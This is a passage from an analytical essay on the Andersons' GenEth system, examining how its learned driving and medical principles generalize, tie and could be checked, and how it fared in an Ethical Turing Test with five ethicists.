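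A further risk is that the same intuitions shape both the scores and the verdicts. An ethicist who already favors taking control may score the danger higher, and the learned principle will then seem to fit the verdicts better than it should. One remedy would be to have people who don't know the verdict assign the scores. This looks feasible, at least with coarse scales, because the three raters who scored android dilemmas for ABHBench worked independently and agreed closely.

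Hooker and Kim also argue that a number cannot represent autonomy properly. They imagine a company that gives false testimony against a manager unjustly accused of fraud, so that she goes to prison and the share price rises. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the total. With only one stockholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many others would gain.

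GenEth does not add up the scores, which weakens this objection. A principle compares each difference with its own lower bound, so a clause can set a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit will offset. The Andersons' medical principle, for example, allows a worker to challenge a patient's refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous, however much the treatment would help. The objection still applies in part, because the program learns such protection only if the ethicists' cases lead it to, whereas Hooker and Kim want to derive respect for autonomy from the logic of acting on reasons.

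### How fine the scale should be

A scale with few steps is easier to apply consistently, but forces different situations into the same score. GenEth starts with a narrow scale and widens it when a case needs more steps. In a 2021 interview, Michael Anderson also argued for a more detailed list of features, because finer divisions help reveal the reasoning behind a decision. He noted that a utilitarian might recognize only one feature, net good. But two actions could produce the same net good while one of them deceives somebody, and a single score would hide the deception. He thought the number of ethically relevant features was probably finite, and Susan Anderson added that a machine built for one domain will have only a limited number to consider.

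The number of possible cases grows quickly with added detail. The treatment dilemma in MedEthEx had only 18. In the driving dilemma, lane-keeping and autonomy can each have five possible differences (from −2 to 2), and the other three duties can each have nine (from −4 to 4). That makes 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations. Many of them would never occur on a road, but six verdicts still cover very little of the range, and the learned principle has to cover the rest.

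### What the lists leave out

The lists omit some things that matter in ethical decisions, including time and probability. The Andersons replied that these are "meta-features" rather than features. They affect what a feature's value is at a given moment and how likely that value is to be correct. A principle should contain only what is ethically relevant and the relations involved, so the Andersons left time and probability to the other parts of a system, which work out the current values before applying the principle. Anderson and Anderson explained in 2015 that a robot can compute these values from earlier input, sense them or ask a user.

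This works well for effects that change over time. If a patient's pain grows the longer a dose is late, the harm score can rise with the pain while the principle stays the same.

Probability is harder to handle. Someone has to decide whether a small chance of death should get the same score as a certain bruise, and that is partly an ethical question. Two people may agree on the odds and on how bad death is but differ on how cautious to be. MedEthEx avoided the problem by using the word "likely" in its definitions, which give no guidance about severe but unlikely harms. If the small risk and the certain bruise got the same score but ethicists treated them differently, GenEth would report a contradiction. The ethicists could resolve it by adding a feature such as risk of death, which would put part of the probability back into the list of features.

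The Andersons also answered two objections to attribute lists from the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. He had defended predicate logic, a richer language that can state relations between things. One objection was that attribute lists require every object to have values for the same fixed set of attributes. The Andersons replied that GenEth's set is not fixed, since features and their ranges expand and contract to fit the current cases. Lisp made this practical because it lets a program change its data structures while running.

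That reply addresses the problem of having to settle the list of features in advance, but at any given moment every case still has a value for every feature. When Case 3 introduced imminent harm, Case 2, in which a driver weaves in and out of the lane, received a 0 for it. The 0 could mean that harm is not an issue, or that nobody considered harm when entering the case. Weaving can injure people, so a careful ethicist might go back and change the score.

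Quinlan's other objection was that rules can only be functions of the listed attributes. The Andersons answered that ethical principles seem to need nothing more, and they saw no need to describe higher-order relations between features. They gave no proof, and the dispute over the television remote in the assisted-living home is a reason for doubt. Whether it is fair to give the remote to one resident depends on who watched her program yesterday, which is a relation between two people and a past event. An ethicist can still enter fairness as 1 or −1, but only after working out what is fair.

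## Learning a principle from the cases

The six driving cases give GenEth twelve lists of numbers: six positive cases that its principle must accept and six negative cases that it must reject. GenEth finds such a principle by inductive logic programming (ILP). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes ILP as a form of machine learning that finds a set of logical rules that generalizes the training examples.

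The rules are Horn clauses. A Horn clause has one conclusion and any number of conditions, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. In GenEth, the conclusion is always that one action is preferable to another, and the conditions are the lower bounds on the duty differences. Clauses with the same conclusion are alternatives, so they are joined by "or" in a principle.

The program stores each clause as a list of its bounds. Suppose the duties are avoiding a collision, keeping to the lane and respecting autonomy, and no difference can be lower than −2. Then the clause (−2, 1, −2) requires only a lane-keeping difference of at least 1, because every pair of actions meets the other two bounds.

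A clause has no upper bounds, so if it accepts one pair of actions, it also accepts any pair in which the first action compares at least as well on every duty. Anderson and colleagues called this a commonsense inference in 2006, which seems right.

### Raising the bounds

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one clause whose bounds are all at their minimum. It accepts every pair of actions in both directions, so it treats all actions as equally preferable.
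2. Raise the bounds until the clause rejects every negative case.
3. If the clause now rejects some positive cases too, add another clause with minimum bounds. Raise these until the new clause rejects every negative case but still accepts at least one of the positive cases that have no clause yet.
4. Repeat step 3 until every positive case has a clause.

The finished principle is complete and consistent, meaning it covers every positive training case and no negative one. Many principles would meet that standard, but the Andersons wanted one no more specific than the cases require, so that it also gives provisional answers about cases nobody has judged. A more cautious program could accept only pairs that do at least as well on every duty as some known positive case, but it would give no answer in most new situations.

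Anderson and colleagues admitted their bolder policy can be "somewhat speculative". The program treats a combination of differences as acceptable until someone enters a case that shows otherwise.

### The first four driving cases

Anderson and Anderson traced the algorithm through the first four driving cases. When the ethicist enters Case 1, in which the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, the program has only three duties. The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Starting from (−2, −2, −2), the program raises the bound on autonomy by one step, which is enough to reject the negative case. The resulting principle, (−2, −2, −1), accepts any action unless it does much worse on autonomy than the alternative. Taking control always has an autonomy difference of −2, so at this point the car would never take over.

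Case 2 shows that this is wrong, since the car should take control when the driver weaves in and out of the lane. Its positive case is (0, 2, −2). The program discards the old principle and starts again from (−2, −2, −2), looking for bounds that reject both negative cases, (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). Raising the lane-keeping and autonomy bounds to −1 does this, but the resulting clause also rejects Case 2's positive case. So the program adds a second clause. Its lane-keeping bound has to go up to 1 to reject the negative version of Case 1, which has a lane-keeping difference of 0.

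Case 3, the trip to the hospital, adds the speed limit and imminent harm as duties but doesn't change the principle, which sets no bound on either duty. (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) already satisfies the first clause because its differences on lane-keeping and autonomy are high enough, and the reverse satisfies neither clause.

In Case 4, the driver is about to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The negative case, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), would satisfy the clause about lane-keeping and autonomy, so the program adds a bound of −3 on harm. It also adds a third clause to cover the positive case, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4).

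| Cases entered | Bounds | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (−2, −2, −1) | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| 1 and 2 | (−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2) | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1; or lane ≥ 1 |
| 1 to 3 | As before, with minimum bounds for the two new duties | No change |
| 1 to 4 | (−4, 1, −2, −4, −4), (−4, −1, −1, −4, −3), (1, −2, −2, −4, −4) | lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3; or collision ≥ 1 |

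The principle learned from four cases fits them all, but it fails on Case 6, where the car is heading toward a person and the driver hasn't begun to brake. Leaving the driver in charge has the differences (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which satisfy the second clause because −2 on harm is above the bound of −3. Taking control satisfies none of the three clauses, so a car following this principle would let the driver hit the person.

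Part of the reason is that the program chose arbitrarily between two duties. In Case 4, taking control does better on both collision and harm, and the program built its new clause on collision. A clause requiring a harm difference of at least 1 would have fitted the four cases equally well, and would have counted in favor of taking control in Case 6. The published algorithm does not specify which bound to raise first. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that other sets of clauses could fit the same cases, and that their program was biased toward restricting as few duties as possible. That bias does not settle the choice here, because both candidate clauses restrict just one duty.

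### The five clauses

From all six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. Anderson and Anderson used it again in 2015 to illustrate case-supported principle-based behavior. In the order in which they printed the clauses, an action is preferable to the alternative if its differences meet any one of these:

| Clause | Conditions | Positive cases it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
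| 2 | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| 4 | speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed limit ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

"Harm" here stands for protecting people from imminent harm, so a higher number is better.

The 2014 paper also matches cases to clauses, but it swaps two of the matches relative to the printed order of the clauses, assigning Case 1 to clause 4 and Case 5 to clause 5. Case 1 has a speed-limit difference of 0, which is too low for clause 4, and Case 5 has an autonomy difference of −2, which is too low for clause 5. The program may have numbered the clauses differently. The paper also matches Case 4 only to clause 2, although the case also satisfies clause 3.

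In the Andersons' informal summary of the principle, staying in the lane is important, the car should avoid damage to vehicles and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The exception for saving a life comes from the second condition in clause 4. If the clause required only a better result on the speed limit, taking control from the driver on the way to the hospital would satisfy it, because the difference on speed is 2. But the difference on harm is −2, which is below the bound, so the clause is not satisfied.

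Clause 5, the only clause with a condition on autonomy, covers the ordinary situation in which the driver is doing nothing dangerous. Leaving the driver in charge satisfies the clause as long as doing so is no more than 1 worse on each of the other duties it lists.

Two details of the principle go beyond what the cases require. First, clause 2 is redundant for these cases, because clause 3 already covers Case 4. The algorithm could easily produce a redundant clause because it sets each positive case aside once it has found a clause for it, and the published steps do not include removing a clause that a later one has made unnecessary.

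The other detail is that clause 5 has a speed-limit bound of −1. A bound of −3 would have been enough to reject all six negative cases, and the clause would then have covered Case 3 too. The tighter bound makes the principle more specific than necessary, contrary to the stated aim, and affects how the car behaves. If a driver speeds as much as the one in Case 3 but has no passenger to save, leaving the driver in charge gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 0). The looser bound would accept that, but the printed one rejects it, and clause 4 accepts taking control. The car therefore takes over, although no ethicist had given a verdict on moderate speeding without an excuse.

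### Why the Andersons rejected weights

Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that a main reason for using ILP was that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties, which they said they had formally proved in 2006. This simpler, linear approach would give each duty a weight, multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results. The first action would be preferable if the total were positive.

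Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx to advise a health care worker whose patient refuses treatment. It learned from four training cases, which are enough to show why weights fail. The cases involve three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The differences below are given in that order.

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Preferable action | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
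| 1 | An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept the refusal | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2 | Medication that could only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors that it is unsafe | Accept the refusal | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
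| 4 | Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Call the three weights n, b and a. Each verdict requires a positive total, which gives four inequalities:

- Case 1: 3a > 4(n + b)
- Case 2: a > b
- Case 3: n + b > a
- Case 4: 2b > a

Cases 2 and 4 together require 2b > a > b, so b must be positive, and therefore a must be too. But Cases 1 and 3 together require 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, so a must be negative. No set of weights can satisfy all four cases, even if negative weights are allowed.

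The difficulty comes from the religious patient. His decision is fully autonomous, and the ethicists thought this was reason enough to accept it, even when he will die. The other three decisions are not fully autonomous, and in those cases quite modest benefits can outweigh autonomy. On the Andersons' scale, moving from partial to full autonomy raises the difference only from 2 to 3. A weighted sum can't give that one step so much weight.

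MedEthEx could do so with a clause. It learned the following four, which between them gave the right answer in all 18 possible cases of the dilemma:

| Conditions | Cases covered out of 18 |
| --- | --- |
| autonomy ≥ 3 | 9 |
| non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 | 2 |
| non-maleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2 | 6 |
| beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2 | 1 |

The first clause lets full autonomy override everything else. The third and fourth clauses set the low threshold for harm and the high threshold for lost benefit.

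The impossibility result depends on how the Andersons scored autonomy. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 6 instead of 2, the difference in autonomy would be 7 instead of 3. Weights of 11 for non-maleficence, 6 for beneficence and 10 for autonomy would then reproduce all 18 verdicts. In the hardest case for autonomy, autonomy would contribute 70 and the other two duties a combined 68.

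The proof still holds for the scale that the Andersons used, but it shows less about the duties themselves than it first appears to. Clauses have a practical advantage, though, because nobody would think of scoring full autonomy as 6 without first knowing which verdicts the weights had to reproduce. The first clause would work with the new score whether it kept its old bound of 3 or had any other bound up to 7. With clauses, the ethicist has to put the degrees of autonomy in the right order but doesn't have to get the distances between them right.

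### The driving cases don't need clauses

The Andersons repeated the argument about weights in a paper whose main example is assisted driving. The six driving cases do not support it. Weights of 1 for collision, 2 for lane-keeping, 1 for autonomy, 1.5 for the speed limit and 2 for harm give a positive total every time:

| Case | Weighted differences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1 × 2) | 2 |
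| 2 | (2 × 2) − (1 × 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (1 × 2) − (1.5 × 2) + (2 × 2) | 3 |
| 4 | (1 × 1) − (1 × 2) + (2 × 4) | 7 |
| 5 | −(1 × 2) + (1.5 × 4) | 4 |
| 6 | −(1 × 2) + (2 × 2) | 2 |

The negative cases have the same totals with a minus sign, so the weights reject all of them. Any other positive weights also work if lane-keeping and harm each have more weight than autonomy, and the weight on speed is more than half the weight on autonomy but less than the combined weights on autonomy and harm.

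An even simpler rule fits the six cases. It selects the action that does better on harm, with ties broken by lane-keeping, then the speed limit, then autonomy. Each duty in this ranking has absolute priority over the next, much like Asimov's laws. The medical cases rule out any such ranking, because autonomy outweighs beneficence in Case 2 and the reverse is true in Case 4, while the actions are equal on non-maleficence in both cases.

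These rules agree on the training cases but disagree on others. Suppose a driver is going extremely fast to get a passenger to a hospital, with the speed scored as in Case 5 and the harm as in Case 3. Leaving the driver in charge gives (0, 0, 2, −4, 2). This satisfies clause 3, and taking control satisfies no clause, so the learned principle lets the driver continue. The fixed ranking also lets the driver continue. The weights in the table above give a weighted total of exactly 0. Raising the weight on speed from 1.5 to 1.6 would still reproduce all six verdicts, but the car would take control in this case.

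No training case settles which answer is correct. GenEth's answer seems more humane, at least if the driver is not endangering anyone else, but it comes from the form of the rule as well as from the ethicists' verdicts. A designer who chose weights would have used the same evidence to build a car that behaves differently.

### Support vector machines and decision trees

The Andersons' other comparisons concern whether people can understand the result. A support vector machine (SVM) is a statistical method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes of examples. The boundary can be curved, so an SVM could handle the medical cases, but the Andersons rated the explanatory power of such models as "next to nil". One can extract rules from a trained SVM, but the Andersons objected that these rules may overlap or leave gaps, or that extracting them may require setting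 some training cases aside.

With only six cases, setting some aside would certainly be a problem. The complaint about overlap is weaker, because GenEth's own clauses overlap. Case 4, for example, satisfies both clause 2 and clause 3. The judgment about explanatory power applies mainly to curved boundaries. A straight boundary is enough for the driving cases, and an SVM with a straight boundary would produce five weights that an ethicist could read and question.

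A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests. A splitting function selects each test according to how well it separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Anderson and Anderson conceded that this method seems more rigorous than ILP, but they rejected it because, whichever splitting function they used on the driving cases, the resulting rule covered fewer non-training examples and was harder to understand than GenEth's principle.

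Wider coverage is not always an advantage. The five-clause principle accepts 15,610 of the 18,225 combinations of differences, or about 86%. A rule that always picks one of the two actions can accept only about half, because whenever it accepts a combination it rejects the reverse. Much of the principle's extra coverage therefore consists of combinations that it accepts in both directions, which leaves the two actions tied.

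The claim about clarity also depends on the tree. The ranking of harm, lane-keeping, speed and autonomy is a small decision tree, and most people would find it easier to remember than five clauses. A splitting function might not produce exactly this tree, but a simple one exists. A decision tree can express any principle that GenEth can learn, because its questions can test the same lower bounds. The two methods differ in how they extend a few verdicts to new cases.

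In 2006, Anderson and colleagues gave further reasons for using ILP. They did not know how duties relate to one another, for example whether the relationships are transitive (if one duty outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, the first outweighs the third), so they wanted a language rich enough to express whatever they found. They also wanted to check automatically that a principle was consistent across all the cases, and to add commonsense knowledge about how duties relate. GenEth uses little of the language's expressive power, since its clauses contain only lower bounds. This restriction makes the principle easier to read, but it also prevents the program from discovering any more complicated relationship that might exist.

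Others in the field shared the Andersons' aim of a machine that can justify its choices. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics (2020)* lists the ability to explain and justify a choice as something an ethical agent should have. It also recommends combining principles with learning from cases, which GenEth does.

### Learning from very few cases

The Andersons also thought ILP was better suited than statistical methods to a field with few training examples. Each case needs agreement among ethicists, so nobody can collect thousands of them. MedEthEx supports this argument, because a principle learned from four cases got the other 14 right. However, those four were well chosen, and the dilemma was small. In the driving domain, four cases produced a principle that failed on both of the next two. It let the driver hit a pedestrian in one and drive far above the speed limit without an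 excuse in the other, Case 5.

Such mistakes are easy to correct when the ethicist enters the right case next. A wrongly entered case is more worrying, because GenEth has to fit every verdict exactly and cannot ignore one as a probable mistake. Suppose that, after the first four cases, the ethicist had entered the pedestrian case and selected "do not take control" by accident. The principle already favored that action, so the program would have found no contradiction and changed nothing. The error would have remained until someone entered a conflicting case or noticed what the clauses allowed.

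## Inspecting a learned principle before using it

GenEth's principles are complete and consistent, but Liao and colleagues apply those words only to the training cases. The five driving clauses are known to give the right answer for twelve of the 18,225 possible combinations of differences. Someone still has to work out what the clauses imply for the other combinations before a car uses them.

Inspection was easy for the medical adviser of Anderson, Anderson and Armen, because an ethicist could read through the answers to all 18 possible combinations in an afternoon. The driving principle has 18,225 combinations, too many to read through, so the ethicist has to start from the clauses and look for situations in which they give the wrong answer.

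### A person ahead and a clear lane

Suppose a person is standing in the road, the next lane is clear, and the driver does not react. The car could take control and swerve. None of the six training cases covers this. The closest is Case 6, but there the car had no room to change lanes.

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take control and swerve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
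| Do not take control | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The difference satisfies clause 2 (collision ≥ 1) and clause 3 (harm ≥ 1), so the principle accepts swerving over staying put. But the reverse difference, (−2, 2, 2, 0, −4), satisfies clause 1, which only requires a lane-keeping difference of at least 1. Each action satisfies a clause when compared with the other, so the principle ranks them equal.

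Anderson and Anderson wrote that the principle is true of two actions when one is preferable to the other, but two actions cannot each be preferable to the other. Liao and colleagues use the more accurate phrase "preferable (or equal)" and add that in a tie the principle gives no ethical justification for choosing either action. Since Anderson and Anderson let a robot take any action from the top group, the car could stay in its lane, hit the person, and still be following its principle.

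Two actions with identical duty values should tie, because nothing the ethicist recorded separates them. But the two actions here differ on four of the five duties, and no ethicist judged them equally good. An ethicist couldn't enter such a judgment, since every case in GenEth must name a preferable action. A tie between actions with different values therefore comes from how the program generalized.

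### Why the clauses tie

GenEth raises a clause's bounds only as far as the negative cases require. The lane clause comes from Case 2, the weaving driver, where the only drawback of taking control was some loss of the driver's autonomy. No training case involved a conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm, so GenEth put no bound on harm, and better lane-keeping satisfies the clause no matter how much harm it causes.

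Clauses 2 and 3 are just as broad, because each is satisfied by any improvement on its own duty, regardless of the other duties. So two actions always tie if one does better on lane-keeping, collision or harm and the other does better on another of the three. Crossing a line ties with staying in the lane even if crossing it would save a life. Across the six training cases, the preferred action does worse only on autonomy and the speed limit.

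In this dilemma, leaving the driver in charge always does better on autonomy by 2, so the other four duties determine the comparison, and they allow 5 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 combinations. The principle favors taking control in 515 of them and leaving the driver in charge in 555. The remaining 2,575, about 71%, are ties, and 2,304 of those involve a conflict among lane-keeping, collision and harm. Many of the combinations would never occur on a road, so a car wouldn't necessarily face a tie 71% of the time. Still, the six verdicts determine much less than the principle's five definite-looking clauses suggest.

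*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the principle as using inequalities to divide a space into regions, with one dimension for each feature. If the horizontal axis is the difference in lane-keeping and the vertical axis is the difference in harm, clause 1 covers everything from 1 rightward and clause 3 covers everything from 1 upward. Reversing a comparison moves its point to the opposite side of the origin. Swerving is at (−2, 4), which clause 3 covers, and its reverse is at (2, −4), which clause 1 covers. Two actions tie whenever the clauses cover both a point and its opposite.

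A tie has some merit here. The weights that fitted the six driving cases give swerving a total of 4, so a car using them would swerve. Raising the weight on lane-keeping from 2 to 5 would still fit all six cases, but the total would be −2 and the car would hit the person. Either way, the weighted sum gives a definite answer that no verdict supports. A more cautious learner, which stayed close to the known positive cases, would accept neither action, so it could not choose. Lawyers face a similar gap between precedents, and *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a talk by Ilaria Canavotto on building a machine's norms piecemeal, as courts do in the common law.

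The tie, then, accurately shows that the cases are missing information. This is useful only if someone checks for ties before the car has to choose an action.

### Two repairs that fit the same cases

The obvious remedy is to enter the swerving case, with taking control as the preferable action. The program must then reject the reverse, (−2, 2, 2, 0, −4), while still accepting Case 2, which is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). A lower bound can separate them only on a duty where the reverse has the lower number, which leaves collision and harm. The lane clause can therefore gain either of two conditions:

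- collision ≥ −1
- harm ≥ −3

Both versions fit all seven cases, but they lead to different behavior elsewhere.

| Situation | Original principle | With the collision bound | With the harm bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person is ahead and the driver does not react | Tie | Take control | Take control |
| The driver swerves around a bale of hay, and taking control would steer back into the lane | Tie | Do not take control | Tie |
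| A bale of hay is ahead and the driver does not react | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| A person is ahead and the driver does not react, with collision and harm scored as in Case 6 | Tie | Tie | Tie |

In both hay situations, the next lane is clear and nobody is at risk. When the driver swerves, the situation is the same as Case 1 except that taking control now means returning to the blocked lane. Taking control has the difference (−2, 2, −2, 0, 0). With the collision bound, this difference fails and the car leaves the driver in control. With the harm bound, it passes because no one would be hurt, so the car might take control and drive into the hay.

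When the driver doesn't react to the hay, neither repair is enough, because clause 5 is also too general. It was meant for ordinary driving and has no bound on collision. Leaving the driver in charge gives (−2, 2, 2, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 5 even though the car is about to crash.

The last row describes the same scene as the first, but with Case 6's lower scores for the danger. Leaving the driver in charge then gives (0, 2, 2, 0, −2), and both repaired versions of the lane clause accept it. An ethicist who had entered the swerving case and checked that the principle now handled it could still get a tie if they scored the same danger slightly differently.

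The two repairs give different results in 384 of the 3,645 combinations. The published algorithm doesn't specify which to use, and the worked example shows no consistent choice. After Case 4, the program built its new clause on collision instead of harm, but it gave an older clause a harm bound of −3 where a collision bound of 0 would have fitted equally well. No ethicist has considered whether the car should take the wheel from a driver who is avoiding some hay, and what it does depends on the order in which a program tries its bounds.

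### What more cases can do

The Andersons wrote that the driving principle rests on relatively few cases and doesn't cover everything one would expect of an assisted driving system. They said more cases would probably refine it.

They were right that more cases help, and two well-chosen ones help a lot. Suppose ethicists say that the car should swerve around the hay when the driver doesn't react, and around the person as scored in Case 6. The hay case forces a collision bound of −1 on both the lane clause and clause 5, and the case with the person forces a harm bound of −1 on the lane clause. The principle then resolves all four situations in the table, and ties fall from 71% of the combinations to 52%.

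The number of cases matters less than which conflicts they cover. A hundred more cases about drivers who weave on an empty road would not change the lane clause. GenEth's suggestions for further cases could help if they target untested conflicts. The Andersons gave this feature only one sentence in each of the 2014 and 2015 papers and did not explain how the program picks its suggestions.

The Andersons describe untested answers as provisional. That is fair as long as an ethicist is reading the answers, but it offers less protection once a car is using the principle.

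### A checking procedure

An ethicist can look for over-general clauses without waiting for a suggestion. The places to look are the duties on which a clause has no bound:

1. Choose a clause and a training case that it covers.
2. Choose a duty that the clause leaves unbounded, and make the preferred action do worse on that duty while keeping the other differences the same.
3. Ask ethicists whether the action is still preferable when it does as badly on that duty as the scale allows. If not, find the mildest loss that changes their verdict.
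4. Enter the new case with the verdict they gave.

When a new case changes only one duty, the search order no longer determines how the program repairs the principle. If Case 2 also included a person whom the driver is steering around, taking control to hold the lane would do worse on harm by 2, and the difference would change from (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, −2, 0, −2). If the ethicists then want the car to leave the driver in charge, only a harm bound can separate the two cases, and the program has to set it at −1. It also matters to ask about the mildest loss, because a case with a harm difference of −4 would produce a bound of only −3, and the clause would still accept somewhat smaller harms.

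A verdict that stays the same is also worth entering. Passing a clause only shows that an action is at least as good as the alternative, so the alternative may also pass a clause when compared with the action, leaving a tie. Once the ethicist enters the verdict, the program has to reject the reverse comparison, which removes the tie.

For the driving principle, this gives twelve clause-duty pairs to check. There is no need to ask about autonomy, because it is already at its minimum in training cases behind clauses 1 to 4, and clause 5 sets a bound on it.

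| Clause | Unbounded duties to check | Example of a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lane) | Collision, speed limit, harm | Should the car return to its lane if it would hit someone there? |
| 2 (collision) | Lane, speed limit, harm | Should the car avoid damage to vehicles by steering toward a pedestrian? |
| 3 (harm) | Collision, lane, speed limit | Should the car prevent a slight injury by wrecking two vehicles? |
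| 4 (speed limit, with a bound on harm) | Collision, lane | Should the car slow to the limit if the vehicle behind will run into it? |
| 5 (ordinary driving) | Collision | Should the car leave the driver in charge when he is about to hit a bale of hay? |

Any ethicist should find the question about the pedestrian easy, but the published principle doesn't favor either action. Steering toward the pedestrian satisfies clause 2 because it reduces damage to vehicles, and the opposite choice satisfies clause 3.

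Twelve questions will not find every problem, because an ethicist might accept a loss on the speed limit or on lane-keeping but not on both together. Checking every combination of unbounded duties as well would bring the total to 25 questions. The procedure also varies only the duties already on the list, so it helps to describe each question as a full scene instead of a row of numbers. An ethicist who pictures the car swerving may ask whether a cyclist is in the next lane.

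The ethicists may disagree on some of the answers. Case 4 supports clause 2, but in that case taking control also prevented a serious injury. Without the injury, the question is whether a car may overrule its driver just to reduce damage to vehicles, and people could reasonably disagree about that. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons applied their demand for consensus to whole domains. Taken strictly, that demand would rule out the whole assisted driving system if the ethicists disagreed on one answer. A designer could try the narrower remedy of removing the disputed option, for example by letting the car take control only when someone is in danger. Whichever remedy the designer chooses, the disagreement should be recorded outside the principle, because within the principle a comparison that divides ethicists can look exactly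 like one that nobody has asked them about.

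## Testing the principle against ethicists

Someone inspecting a principle finds only the problems they think to look for. The Andersons also ran what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compared their principles with the judgments of a small group of ethicists, most of them from outside the project. The ethicists picked the preferable action in each dilemma, and the Andersons counted how often the principle favored the same one. The machine passes if a "significant number" of answers match, but the Andersons don't specify how many.

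The test is named after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which a person questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson valued Turing's game because it bypassed disagreements about how to define intelligence, and they wanted a test that did the same for "ethical". In their version, nobody has to guess who gave an answer, so it is a questionnaire with an answer key. They argued that it holds the principle to the highest standards because the machine has to match ethicists, and that a rising number of matches would be evidence of improvement.

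### One trial with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson reported a single trial in 2014 and again in 2015. It had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains in which GenEth had produced a principle: medication reminders, treatment refusal, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The Andersons described 28 questions "in each of the four domains", but five ethicists would then have given 560 answers. The reported count was 140, so 28 must be the total.

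Seventeen of the questions were training cases: four about medication, four about treatment, three about search and rescue, and all six driving cases. The other 11 were new.

The five ethicists chose the principle's action in 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%. The project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed every time. The other four disagreed three, three, four and seven times, so their individual agreement ranged from 75% to 89%. The Andersons called the result promising.

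The GenEth paper acknowledges that the project's ethicist would naturally agree on the training cases, but describes this ethicist's perfect agreement on new cases as reassuring. I find it weak evidence, because someone who has worked on the features and cases knows what the principle is supposed to capture and will tend to see a new dilemma in the same terms. Without this ethicist's answers, agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

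That is only a small drop, but leaving out the project's ethicist makes a bigger difference to the claim of consensus. According to the Andersons, the 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 dilemmas, and the dissenters were never a majority. With five ethicists, each of those dilemmas had one or two dissenters, so six must have had two and five must have had one.

| Dilemmas | All five ethicists (with the principle – against) | The four outsiders |
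| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

The four outside ethicists therefore split two against two on six of the 28 dilemmas, more than a fifth of the test. The Andersons took the majorities on all 28 as a consensus among these ethicists, but in those six the project's own ethicist cast the deciding vote. The outsiders were about as far from consensus on those six as four people can be, unless they understood the questions differently.

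### No principle could have scored higher

The highest score that any set of answers could get from the four outsiders follows from the same table. Where all four agreed, the best possible answer matches four of them. Where they split three to one, it matches three, and where they split evenly, it matches two:

17 × 4 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 95

The principle scored exactly 95. The missing 15% therefore reflects how much the ethicists disagreed with one another, and no principle could have scored higher. If every question had two options, two outsiders picked at random would have agreed with each other about 77% of the time, less often than they agreed with the principle. Any rule that always sides with the majority will agree with the members of a group more than they agree among themselves, so this result doesn't make the machine a better ethicist than they are.

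It also means the trial cannot be a baseline for the incremental improvement the Andersons had in mind. If they had refined the principle and given the same questions to the same ethicists, the number of matches could only have stayed the same or fallen.

The Andersons believed they could improve the result "by simply rewording test questions to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This could be reasonable. One of the new driving questions reads only, "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit", so one ethicist may imagine an empty highway and another a street beside a school. They may then give different answers even though they agree completely about the ethics, in which case adding a sentence about the traffic would remove the disagreement.

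But with a more pointed question, ethicists may no longer have to work out for themselves what is relevant. Suppose the question explained that taking control would bring the car within the speed limit, override the driver and make no difference to anyone's safety. It would then contain the Andersons' list of features, and anything missing from the list, such as the danger of startling a driver by seizing the wheel, would be missing from the question too. Outside ethicists are the people most likely to notice a missing feature, and this wording would make it harder for them to do so.

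A safer approach is to add facts to the scene without naming the features, and to ask everyone who disagrees for a reason. The Andersons already had a way to sort such reasons into disputes about features, degrees and weights, but they did not publish such an analysis of the 17 dissents. A few sentences of explanation from each dissenter might have been more useful than the overall percentage.

### Training questions, new questions and guessing

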